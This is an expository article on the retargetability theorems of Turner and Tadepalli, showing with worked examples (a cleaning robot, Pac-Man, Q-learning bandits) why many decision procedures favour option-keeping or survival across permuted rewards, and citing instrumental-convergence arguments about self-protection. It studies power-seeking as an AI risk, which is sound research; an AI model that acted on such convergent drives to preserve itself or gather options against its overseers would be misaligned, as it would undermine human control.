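# Why learning algorithms tend to produce option-keeping policies across permuted reward functions

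## Reward functions, learning algorithms and the policies they produce

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is a number the program receives from its environment after an action. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon, Go and Atari games. The same learning program can usually learn quite different behaviour when researchers change which events earn the reward.

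In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied decision procedures that can be redirected from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one by rearranging which outcomes get which rewards. They proved that, ties aside, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function make such a procedure favour the larger set. Reaching the larger set often means staying alive or keeping choices open, so a program that nobody designed to protect itself could still learn to do so under most of the rewards it might be given. Whether it does depends on the indirect process by which the learning algorithm turns a reward function into behaviour.

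### An environment with five rooms

The usual mathematical setting is the finite Markov decision process, or MDP. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, include rewards in the process. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start with a "rewardless MDP" so that they can vary the rewards while keeping the environment fixed.

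A cleaning robot starts each run in a doorway. If it goes left, it enters a closet, the door locks and the run ends. If it goes right, it reaches a hall, where it can go left to the kitchen or right to the garden. The run ends in either place. There are five states, with two actions in the doorway and two in the hall, and every transition is certain. The smaller set of outcomes, A, contains only the closet, and the larger set, B, contains the kitchen and the garden. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. It is option-keeping if it avoids steps that permanently shrink the set of outcomes the robot can reach. No first step keeps all three outcomes reachable, but going right keeps two and going left keeps one.

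A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the robot collects on arrival. Suppose the closet pays 4, the garden 5, and the hall and kitchen nothing. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Going left to the closet returns 4. Going right twice returns 0 + 5γ, which is 4.5 when γ is 0.9, so going right is better. When γ is below 0.8, going left is better. A policy is optimal for a reward function and a discount factor if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

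Sutton and Barto treat the end of a run as a state that gives zero reward from then on. Turner and colleagues instead let the robot stay in the final state and keep collecting its reward. In the five-room house, this multiplies both returns by 1/(1 − γ) without changing their order.

### Tabular Q-learning

Anyone who knows the transitions and the rewards can calculate an optimal policy. A learning program has to find one from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does this with a table. The table has one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and the entry is a running estimate of the return from taking a in s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After every step the program changes one entry:

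Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state just reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and it is zero if the run has ended. The first two terms in the bracket add up to a new estimate of the return, and the whole bracket is that estimate minus the old entry. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the program adds to the old entry.

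Suppose the robot starts in the doorway with every entry at zero, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and moves right twice to reach the garden. The first step changes nothing, because the hall gives no reward and its own entries are still zero. The second step raises the hall's entry for "right" to 2.5. On the next trip, the doorway's entry for "right" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.5, or 1.125. Four more trips raise it to 2.25, 3.09, 3.66 and 4.01. The entry gradually approaches its true value of 4.5, and takes six trips in total to exceed the closet's immediate reward of 4.

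The update rule doesn't specify how the program chooses its actions while it learns. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest entry. An epsilon-greedy learner usually does the same, but with a small probability ε it picks uniformly at random among all the actions. The programmer must also choose the table's initial values and a rule for breaking ties between equal entries.

In the five-room house, the learner's starting values and tie-breaking rule decide the outcome. Consider a greedy learner that starts from zeros and breaks ties at random. If it tries the closet first, the entry for "left" rises to 2 while the entry for "right" stays at 0, and from then on it always goes left. To end up going right, it has to find the garden and then pick right once more before it has ever tried the closet. The chance of this is one in six. If the learner instead breaks every tie in favour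 of "left", the chance is zero. If every entry starts at 10, far above any reward in the house, each visit lowers an entry, so the greedy learner moves on to whatever it has tried less. It visits the closet four times and then always goes to the garden, without making any random moves.

Random exploration corrects the first case slowly. With ε at 0.1, a robot that favours the closet goes right in about 5% of runs. It needs at least six such trips before its preference changes, which takes well over a hundred runs on average. If training stops after fifty runs, the robot will usually still go to the closet.

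Sutton and Barto report that the table converges with probability 1 to the true optimal values if the program keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. They add that practitioners seldom use step sizes that meet these conditions. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the learned policy may take to become optimal.

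A learner can fall well short of the optimal policy, as Sutton and Barto showed in a test on 2,000 random problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions. They drew the true value of every action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and added noise of the same variance to each reward. Over 1,000 steps, the greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action were low and it never tried that action again. A learner that chose at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1) usually found the best action, but took it at most 91% of the time, because only a tenth of its random choices landed on that action.

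That last figure mixes up what a program does during training with what it has learned. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a grid with a cliff along one side, shows the difference. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the cliff's edge, but during training the robot keeps falling off because it sometimes moves at random. From here on, "learned policy" means the greedy policy read from the table when training stops.

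Q-learning can favour a branch with more actions because of a bias in its value estimates, an effect the theorems do not rely on. Sutton and Barto give an example in which going right from the start state ends the run with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the run with a random reward of mean −0.1 and variance 1, so going left is always a mistake. Yet Q-learning strongly favours left early in training, and even late on, with ε and α both at 0.1, it goes left about 5% more often than it should. This happens because the update rule uses the maximum of the estimated action values, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually positive even when every true value is negative. Double Q-learning, a variant that uses one table to choose the action with the highest estimate and another to estimate its value, almost removes the effect. The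 tendency the theorems describe can appear even when the rewards have no noise.

### Reward function, optimal policy, learned policy

People who talk loosely about "what the reward makes the robot do" conflate the reward function, the optimal policy and the policy that training produces. In the robot's house, the reward function is a list of numbers. The optimal policy is to go right twice, which follows from those numbers, the transitions and the discount factor, and involves no learning. The policy that training produces depends on all of these and also on the step size, the exploration, the starting values, the tie-breaking and the number of runs. The greedy learner that started from zeros ended up with the optimal policy one time in six.

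Turner and Tadepalli formalise the last distinction. In their account, a training process takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and outputs a probability distribution over policies. Retargetability is a property of the process, while power-seeking is a property of a policy it produces. In a footnote, they also warn against assuming that a trained policy pursues its reward. Reward changes a neural network during training, but it does not ensure that the network will keep maximising reward in situations unlike those it trained on.

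The question is what the learned policies have in common when the reward function varies but the environment, the learning algorithm and all the algorithm's settings stay fixed.

A result about optimal policies need not hold for learned ones. The rewards 4, 0 and 5 can be assigned to the closet, the kitchen and the garden in six ways. With γ at 0.9, going right is optimal under four of the six, because stopping at the closet is optimal only when its reward is 5. The greedy learner that starts from zeros and breaks ties at random behaves differently. It ends up in the closet five times in six whenever the closet's reward is above zero, which is true of four of the six arrangements. So the optimal policy goes to the larger set of outcomes under four arrangements, while the learned policy usually goes to the smaller set under four. Any theorem that extends the result to learned policies needs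 a condition on the learner that rules this case out.

### From an informal claim to a theorem

The idea that very different goals call for the same means is older than any of this mathematics. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Self-protection and the acquisition of resources were among them. (The date varies between sources because Omohundro posted the paper online on 30 November 2007, and the conference proceedings came out the following February.)

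Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the clearest example. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, whether or not it values its own existence. Bostrom disliked calling such aims "drives", since we wouldn't say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though they file them because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

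Both arguments rest on what an intelligent agent would have reason to do, and Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to recognise those reasons more reliably. Both leave unspecified how wide a "wide range" of goals is and which environments have the property, so critics could still argue that the whole worry came from projecting human instincts onto machines.

Turner and colleagues tried to settle that dispute with a proof. Their paper appeared online in 2019 and at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021, so people often call its results the 2021 theorems. They showed that certain symmetries in an MDP are enough to make option-keeping optimal for most reward functions, and they defined POWER, a measure of how much an agent can achieve from a given state. To prove this, they compared reward functions with their own permutations, without appealing to an agent's insight. But the theorems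 cover only optimal policies, and they left learned policies to future work.

In a November 2021 blog post, Turner extended the result to decision-makers that are not optimal. The post's main example was the satisficer, which picks at random among all the options that are good enough. Satisficers also tend to keep their options open, because the proof relied on the choice changing with the rewards when they are permuted, rather than on optimality. The post also applied the argument to an actual training process, using a small Q-learning problem.

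*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis of May 2022, presents the two results in successive chapters, the first on optimal policies and the second on "parametrically retargetable" procedures. Turner and Tadepalli put the second chapter online as a paper in June 2022, and NeurIPS published it later that year. Retargetability is the condition on the learner that was needed in the five-room house example. Roughly, whenever the procedure favours the smaller set of outcomes, a suitable rearrangement of the rewards must make it favour the larger one. The greedy robot that starts from zeros does not meet this condition. A swap that moves the zero into the closet sends the robot right, but no single swap does that for every arrangement under which the robot goes left.

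## The orbit-counting argument in a three-outcome Pac-Man

A game with three outcomes is enough to define retargetability exactly and prove its consequences. Turner and Tadepalli use one based on Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can finish the game by eating a cherry or an apple. The smaller set of outcomes, A, contains only death, and the larger set, B, contains the cherry and the apple.

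The three-outcome game simplifies an example by Turner and colleagues, who used the movements of the real game without its score. In their version, every "game over" state shows the final screen, so dying now and dying an hour later are different outcomes. Their result therefore concerns only immediate death, and a policy that avoids it may still steer Pac-Man into a ghost later.

Both versions count only the reward of the outcome in which the game settles, so the discount factor and the length of the route make no difference. The best policies by this standard are average-optimal, meaning they maximise long-run average reward.

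### Six ways to hand out 10, 5 and 0

Suppose the three outcomes pay 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

A player who always goes for the highest reward dies under two of the six reward functions and survives under four. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because each outcome gets the highest number in two rows and B has two of the three outcomes.

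A pairing argument gives the same count and generalises better. In the row 10, 5, 0, death is best. Swapping the rewards of death and the cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and swapping those of death and the apple gives 0, 5, 10. The same swaps turn the row 10, 0, 5 into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. So each row in which death is best leads to two in which a fruit is best, and the four resulting rows are all different. The argument works for any player, including one that does not maximise reward, as long as these swaps turn each row in which the player favours death into two in which it favours a fruit.

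### Orbits and majorities

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its distinct permutations. The table above shows one complete orbit, which has six members because the three rewards all differ. The rewards 1, 0, 0 have an orbit of three, and 7, 7, 7 an orbit of one. If only some reward functions are allowed, the orbit includes only the allowed ones.

Let p(A | R) be the probability that a decision procedure ends up in A when its reward function is R, and define p(B | R) in the same way. R favours B if p(B | R) is greater than p(A | R), favours A if it is smaller, and is a tie if they are equal. The procedure has an n-to-one tendency towards B if every orbit satisfies

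(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A)

The maximiser in the table has a two-to-one tendency, since its counts are four and two. Turner and colleagues had defined only the case n = 1. They compared that case to a vote in which each permutation gets one ballot and B wins or ties. Counting permutations equally is a convention, since people may be far more likely to write some than others.

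The inequality has to hold within each orbit, so it requires no assumption about how large rewards usually are or which sets of reward values are common.

### Two definitions of retargetability

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every reward function R that favours A into a function φR that favours B. For the Pac-Man maximiser, φ can swap death and the cherry, which turns both rows that favour death into rows that favour the cherry.

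The same φ has to work for every reward function that favours A. The greedy robot in the five-room house doesn't meet this requirement. A permutation never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so no φ can map the robot's four closet arrangements into the two that send it to the right.

Simple retargetability guarantees only that B does at least as well as A in every orbit. Turner and colleagues had wondered whether a million suitable permutations would mean a stronger tendency than a single one. Turner and Tadepalli answered yes, using a more demanding definition. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every member R that favours A:

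1. Each of φ₁R, …, φₙR favours B.
2. Each of them is an allowed reward function.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same result, even from different starting points: if i and j differ, φᵢR is not equal to φⱼR′ for any member R′ that favours A.

The second condition matters when designers restrict the rewards. If they allow only the two rows in which death has a reward of 10, neither allowed permutation leads to a fruit, and both favor A.

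The input to the procedure need not be a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a rule that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers retargets the rule, so it has a five-to-one tendency towards the fruit, although there are only two fruits. A rule that chooses death for every number except 1 has the opposite tendency. In both cases, the tendency depends on how the choice responds to the input, not on the size of B.

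### Why B wins by at least n to one

Turner and Tadepalli prove in Theorem 3.6 that every n-retargetable procedure has an n-to-one tendency. The proof works by counting within a single orbit. Let O_A be the set of orbit members that favour A, and O_B the set that favour B.

First, we apply φ₁ to every member of O_A. A permutation can be undone, so different reward functions stay different, and the result is a set of |O_A| reward functions, where |O_A| is the number of members of O_A. By the first two conditions, these new reward functions are all allowed and favour B, so they all belong to O_B.

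Next, do the same with φ₂, φ₃ and so on up to φₙ. This gives n sets inside O_B, each with |O_A| members. By the third condition no two of these sets share a member, so together they contain n × |O_A| reward functions. O_B must be at least that large:

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁O_A| + … + |φₙO_A| = n × |O_A|

In the Pac-Man table, O_A contains 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5. Swapping death and the cherry turns them into 5, 10, 0 and 0, 10, 5, and swapping death and the apple turns them into 0, 5, 10 and 5, 0, 10. These four reward functions make up all of O_B. In general, O_B may also contain reward functions that none of the permutations reach, so the result is "at least n" rather than "exactly n". If no member of the orbit favours A, the inequality holds trivially.

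The two-to-one result fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule for rewards 1, 2 and 3. The rule favours death when the rewards for death, cherry and apple are, in that order, (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and it favours the fruit in the other three orders. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's turns any order that favours death into one that favours the fruit, and so does swapping it with the apple's. Each order that favours death therefore has two retargeting swaps, but both swaps lead to the same three orders. The rule favours death in three orders and the fruit in three, so its tendency is only one-to-one.

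### What the fraction n/(n + 1) covers

Authors often restate an n-to-one tendency as the claim that at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations favour B. This is correct only if ties are treated properly. The fraction is two thirds for Pac-Man with two fruits and about 99.9% for a version with a thousand ways to end the game alive.

Suppose that a members of an orbit favour A, b favour B and t are ties. The theorem gives b ≥ na. Two statements follow:

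- Among the members that are not ties, B's share is b/(a + b), which is at least n/(n + 1).
- Among all members, the share in which B does at least as well as A is (b + t)/(a + b + t), which is also at least n/(n + 1).

The theorem sets no lower limit on b/(a + b + t), the share of all permutations that strictly favour B. For example, suppose the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. In two of the three permutations, death and one fruit have reward 1, so A and B tie because a maximiser that breaks ties at random is equally likely to choose either. In the third, both fruits have reward 1 and B is strictly favoured, so the share is one third.

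Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021) introduced the fraction, for optimal policies only. The post counts ties as optimal, but Turner conjectured that B is strictly better at the same rate for almost all reward functions. This is easy to see with outcomes as simple as Pac-Man's, because a maximiser faces a tie only if two rewards are equal.

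The post also contains a second conjecture, for cases where B's size is not a whole multiple of A's. Suppose two endings are deaths and 51 are not. The 51 endings contain 25 separate pairs with one left over, so n is 25 and the guaranteed share is 25/26, or 96.15%. Turner expected a count using all 51 to give a slightly higher figure. If Pac-Man can reach each ending with certainty and one reward is higher than all the others, the exact share is 51/53, or 96.23%, because each of the 53 endings gets the top reward equally often.

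### Players that do not maximise

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the same post, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One reason he gave was that real policies are not optimal. Theorem 3.6 avoids this objection because none of its conditions involves optimality.

Turner and Tadepalli worked out the Pac-Man choice for four kinds of player. A maximiser takes the outcome with the highest reward, and a minimiser takes the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks at random with probabilities proportional to e^(reward/T), so it favours outcomes with higher rewards but doesn't always choose the best one. Raising the temperature, T, makes its choice more random. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose reward meets a set threshold.

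The probability of dying depends only on what death pays. Each of the three middle columns below therefore covers two of the six permutations.

| Player | Chance of death if death pays 10 | If death pays 5 | If death pays 0 | Favour B / favour A / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
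| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |

The minimiser behaves like a maximiser with the sign of every reward flipped. It picks the outcome with the lowest reward, which is death in two of the six permutations, the same number as for the maximiser.

The satisficer shows why the treatment of ties matters. Turner and Tadepalli's caption states that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour B for all four players, but by their own figures only two of the six do for the satisficer, and the other four are tied. The theorem still holds, because no permutation favours A and two is more than twice zero. For this player, though, "two-to-one" does not mean that survival is likelier than death in two thirds of cases.

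The guarantee holds at other settings, though the score changes. With a threshold of 7, the satisficer accepts only the outcome that pays 10 and behaves like the maximiser. With a threshold of 0, it accepts everything and has a two-in-three chance of survival under all six permutations. With a threshold of 11, it accepts nothing, and all six are ties. The Boltzmann chooser also favours B under all six once T exceeds about 10.4, because the two fruits together are then more likely to be chosen than death, even when death pays 10.

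Turner and Tadepalli proved the same n-to-one result for several other rules. One draws k options at random and takes the best of them. With k = 2 (the same option may be drawn twice), Pac-Man dies with probability 5/9 when the reward for death is 10, 3/9 when it is 5 and 1/9 when it is 0, so the count is again four to two. Another rule is the quantiliser, proposed as a milder alternative to maximising, which ranks the options by reward and draws at random from a fixed top fraction. The proof for quantilisers assumes that all options are equally likely before the ranking. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it is enough for every option in B to be at least as likely as every option in A. Some condition of this kind is needed, because a quantiliser that starts with 98% of its probability on death and draws from the whole range will nearly always choose death, whatever the rewards are.

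A rule that ignores the rewards can be retargetable too. If Pac-Man picks one of the three endings at random and then steers towards it, B has a two-thirds chance under every permutation. The conditions hold trivially because no reward function makes the rule more likely to choose A than B. This rule differs from pressing buttons at random, which would probably get Pac-Man killed early.

In contrast, the rule that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn" always chooses A. All six permutations of the rewards therefore favour death, and none can be turned into one that favours a fruit. B is as large here as in every other example, but its size has no effect. The stubborn rule and the random rule both ignore the rewards. They differ because the stubborn rule treats death differently from the other outcomes, for a reason that no permutation of the rewards can change.

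### Why expected utility is enough

The examples so far could be a lucky selection, but a more general result of Turner and Tadepalli covers every rule based only on expected utilities. Here an option may be a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the outcomes. The lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7) gives no chance of death, a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple. Its expected utility is the average reward, weighted by those probabilities. A rule qualifies if the chance that it picks from a given set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and of the options on the whole menu. All the players in the table follow such rules, and even an odd rule such as "take the option with expected utility closest to 7" qualifies.

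Rules of this kind cannot tell outcomes apart by name. Let φ swap the rewards of death and the cherry. After the swap, the cherry is worth what death was worth before, death is worth what the cherry was worth, and the menu as a whole offers the same values. So the probability of choosing the cherry under φR equals the probability of choosing death under R, and the other way round. If R favours death, it follows that

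p(B | φR) ≥ p(cherry | φR) = p(death | R) > p(B | R) ≥ p(cherry | R) = p(death | φR)

The two "≥" signs hold because the cherry is in B, so a rule is at least as likely to choose something from B as to choose the cherry. The ">" sign is the assumption that R favours death. Together, the inequalities show that φR favours B. Swapping death and the apple works the same way, which gives two retargeting permutations.

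The third condition requires that the two swaps never produce the same reward function, which is where the rule for rewards 1, 2 and 3 failed. Suppose R and R′ both favour death, and that swapping death and the cherry in R gives the same function, S, as swapping death and the apple in R′. The apple is then as likely under S as death is under R′. It is also as likely under S as it is under R, because swapping death and the cherry doesn't affect the apple. Death under R′ is therefore exactly as likely as the apple under R, which is less likely than death under R because R favours death. The same reasoning applied to the cherry makes death under R less likely than death under R′. These conclusions contradict each other, so the two swaps never produce the same function. The third condition holds, and the tendency is two-to-one.

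The first equality does not hold for the stubborn rule, which chooses death with probability 1 under R but chooses the cherry with probability 0 after the swap.

### Set copies, and why a larger B is not enough

The argument worked because swapping labels turned "certain death" into "a certain cherry", which is one of the options in B. In general, B contains a copy of A if swapping outcome labels in pairs turns A into a subset of B. It contains n copies if there are n such relabellings and each leaves the copies made by the others in place. For example, the set of cherry and apple contains two copies of the set with only death.

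B can have more options than A and still contain no copy of it. Suppose that going right no longer lets Pac-Man choose his fruit. He can only choose between two doors, one with a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple, the other with the odds reversed. In the order death, cherry, apple, the sets are

A = {(1, 0, 0)} and B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}

B has two options, while A has one. But permuting the outcome labels can only turn one certain outcome into another, not into a 30–70 gamble. The result for a maximiser with rewards 1, 1 and 0 is as follows.

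| Death | Cherry | Apple | Value of A | Best value in B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

The smaller set does better under two of the three reward functions. When only one fruit gives reward, Pac-Man can't be sure of getting it, whereas it can always be sure of dying.

Not every orbit gives this result. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the larger set, B, wins in two of the three arrangements. With rewards of 10, 0 and a middle value, B wins in four of the six arrangements if the middle value is below 7, and A does if it is above 7. The threshold is 7 because that is the most a door can offer when one fruit is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing. Without the copy condition, the result depends on the reward values, so the theorem's claim no longer holds for every orbit.

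Turner and Tadepalli also require each relabelling to leave the full menu unchanged, including any options that belong to neither A nor B. The game in which Pac-Man can choose either fruit shows why, if we add an orange that he can get only by tossing a coin between it and the cherry, or between it and the apple. B still contains two copies of A. If the four outcomes pay 10, 9, 0 and 0, there are twelve permutations. Death is the best option in four of them: the three in which it pays 10, and the one in which it pays 9 and the orange pays 10. The cherry or the apple is best in six. In the last two, the orange pays 10, one of the other fruits pays 9, and a coin toss between them, worth 9.5, is best. Without the coin tosses, the cherry or the apple would be best in those two as well, so the tosses reduce their lead over death from eight to four to six to four, which is short of two-to-one.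 The example violates the condition because swapping death and the cherry would turn the toss between the cherry and the orange into one between death and the orange, which is not on the menu.

### Which set is likelier, and by how much

The theorem counts the permutations under which B is likelier than A, regardless of how much likelier. For example, a procedure could give the fruit a 51% chance and death a 49% chance in the four cases where a fruit has the highest reward, and give death a 99% chance in the two cases where death does. This procedure is 2-retargetable, and B is likelier than A in four of the six cases. But averaged over all six, Pac-Man dies about 66% of the time.

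Head counts also don't combine into a ranking. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that their results hold only for one pair at a time, because the permutations that agree on one comparison need not be those that agree on the next. The comparisons can even run in a circle. Take a reward of 1 on one outcome and 0 on the others, and a procedure that chooses with these probabilities:

| Outcome chosen | Reward on death | Reward on cherry | Reward on apple |
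|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Cherry | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Apple | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

Death is more likely than the cherry in two of the three columns, the cherry is more likely than the apple in two, and the apple is more likely than death in two, so the comparisons form a cycle. Summing each outcome's probabilities over the orbit avoids the cycle and here gives a three-way tie.

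For rules that depend only on expected utility, the average probabilities support the count of cases. Swapping the rewards of two outcomes swaps their probabilities, so death, cherry and apple have the same average probability over a whole orbit. That average is one third if the rule always picks an outcome. The rows for the maximiser, the minimiser, the Boltzmann chooser and the satisficer all match this. The satisficer strictly favours survival in only two of the six cases, but its average probability of survival is still two thirds. A program that learns by trial and error has equal averages in this way only if swapping the rewards of two outcomes also swaps its chances of learning to reach them.

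## A proof for Q-learning with three to five actions

For most training processes, nobody can calculate how likely each learned policy is, so in the November 2021 blog post Turner used a problem small enough to solve exactly. From the start state, the actions Up, Right and Down each lead to a different outcome and end the run. Set A contains only the outcome of Down, and set B contains the outcomes of Up and Right. A problem that repeats a single choice many times is called a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and its actions are called arms.

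Every action in a bandit ends the run, so no action keeps options open, and B is only the larger set of endings. The example can still show whether swapping the rewards between actions swaps the learner's probabilities of choosing those actions in the same way.

### One reward among three actions

The learner uses tabular Q-learning for 100 steps and returns to the start after each one. Every entry in its table starts at −100, and the discount factor is 1. The step size is also 1, so each update replaces the old entry with the reward just received. One outcome has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. These rewards never vary, so one try is enough to learn an action's exact value.

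Suppose Down pays. The learner settles on a different action only if it never tries Down. On the first step all three entries are equal, so it picks at random and misses Down with probability 2/3. Say it picks Up. The entry for Up rises to 0, far above −100, and the learner then repeats Up except when it moves at random. In Turner's version a random move goes to one of the two actions other than the greedy one, so each step has a chance of ε/2 of reaching Down. If a random move finds Right, that entry also rises to 0 and ties with Up, but the chance of reaching Down stays the same. The learner has to miss Down on all 99 remaining steps:

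P(never tries Down) = (2/3)(1 − ε/2)⁹⁹

With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.4%. If random moves can land on any of the three actions, as in the five-room house, ε/3 replaces ε/2 and the figure is 2.3%. A learner that never finds Down is equally likely to finish with Up or Right. The same calculation applies when one of the other outcomes is rewarded.

| Outcome that pays 1 | Chance of learning Down | Chance of learning Up or Right | Favours |
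|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 99.6% | 0.4% | A |
| Up | 0.2% | 99.8% | B |
| Right | 0.2% | 99.8% | B |

The count is two-to-one, as it was for the Pac-Man maximiser. This time the figures include the runs in which training fails.

With shorter training, more of the arrangements favour B. After six steps, the learner still has a 52% chance of not having tried Down, even when Down is the rewarded action, so all three arrangements favour B. From the seventh step onwards, the arrangement that rewards Down favours A.

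### Starting values above and below the rewards

A starting value of −100 makes the learner's task harder, because whatever it tries first looks much better than everything it hasn't tried. The greedy robot in the five-room house got stuck in the closet for the same reason. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a two-action example in which left has a reward of 0.1 and right has a reward of 1. A greedy learner that starts with values of zero has a one-half probability of never finding the better action.

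If the three entries in Turner's problem start at +100, the learner tries every action without any random moves, as it did with high starting values in the five-room house. After three greedy steps, the table contains the three true rewards. According to *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), a paper on a sliding-tile puzzle, high starting values can make training much longer, because the learner has to bring down the inflated entries before it can exploit the best action. Here the delay is tiny, because with a step size of 1 a single visit corrects an entry.

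A starting value is optimistic or pessimistic only relative to the rewards. A value of −100 is pessimistic when the rewards are 0 and 1, but it would be optimistic if they were −200 and −300. No single number lies above the rewards in every orbit, so a theorem about all reward functions has to cover both optimistic and pessimistic starting values.

In Turner's example, the count is two-to-one with either starting value. The high starting value only raises the chance of learning the rewarded action from 99.6% to almost exactly 100%.

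### Five arms and a bound that depends on exploration

Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for five actions. They had in mind the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A contains only "down" and B contains the other four actions. Each action has a fixed reward, the step size is again 1, and an epsilon-greedy learner trains for 100 trials.

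Their Lemma C.1 concerns reward functions under which one arm pays strictly more than all the others. After T trials, with T at least 5, the probability that the learner settles on this arm is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

In the worst case, the best arm is never the greedy choice, so the learner can find it only through a random move and has an ε/4 chance of doing so on each trial.

Proposition C.2 uses the lemma to show that the learner is 4-retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if a reward function favours A, A's arm must have a strictly higher reward than every other arm, and the learner almost certainly settles on it. Swapping its reward with another arm's makes the learner almost certain to settle on that arm instead. The four swaps give four different reward functions, because each makes the learner almost certain to settle on a different arm. Theorem 3.6 then gives Corollary C.3,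 a four-to-one tendency towards B.

The probability meant by "almost certainly" depends on ε, which Turner and Tadepalli do not specify. The table compares their bound with the exact probability when A's arm gives a reward of 1, the others give 0 and all Q-table entries start at −100. The exact probability is 1 − (4/5)(1 − ε/4)ᵀ⁻¹, by the same reasoning as with three actions. The last column counts the five possible positions of the reward.

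| ε | Trials | Lemma's lower bound | Exact chance of learning A's arm | Favour B / favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 5 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4 / 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 5 / 0 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4 / 1 |

With ε at 0.1 and 100 trials, the proof works. With ε at 0.01, the lemma guarantees a probability of only 0.22, so the proof no longer shows that the learner almost certainly settles on A's arm when that arm has the highest reward. After 100 trials, the bound is above one half only if ε is greater than about 0.028. The four-to-one result still appears in the table where the proof fails, which suggests that it has a different cause.

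A tendency over actions can also work against survival. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player dies unless the first move is "down". Counting actions would still favour the other four, even though they are all fatal and staying alive is optimal for most reward functions over later outcomes. They consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful.

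### Four-to-one from symmetry alone

The four-to-one result holds for any symmetric learner, meaning one for which swapping the rewards of two arms also swaps the probabilities of learning to choose them. The learner doesn't have to find the best arm.

Let a₁ be A's arm, and let p(a | R) be the probability that training on reward function R ends with arm a. Suppose R favours A. The learner always ends with exactly one arm, so A and B share the whole probability and p(a₁ | R) must be above one half. Let φᵢ swap the rewards of a₁ and another arm aᵢ. By symmetry,

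p(aᵢ | φᵢR) = p(a₁ | R) > 1/2

Since aᵢ belongs to B, the new reward function favours B. This is true for all four swaps, so the first condition for 4-retargetability holds. The second condition holds because every reward function is allowed.

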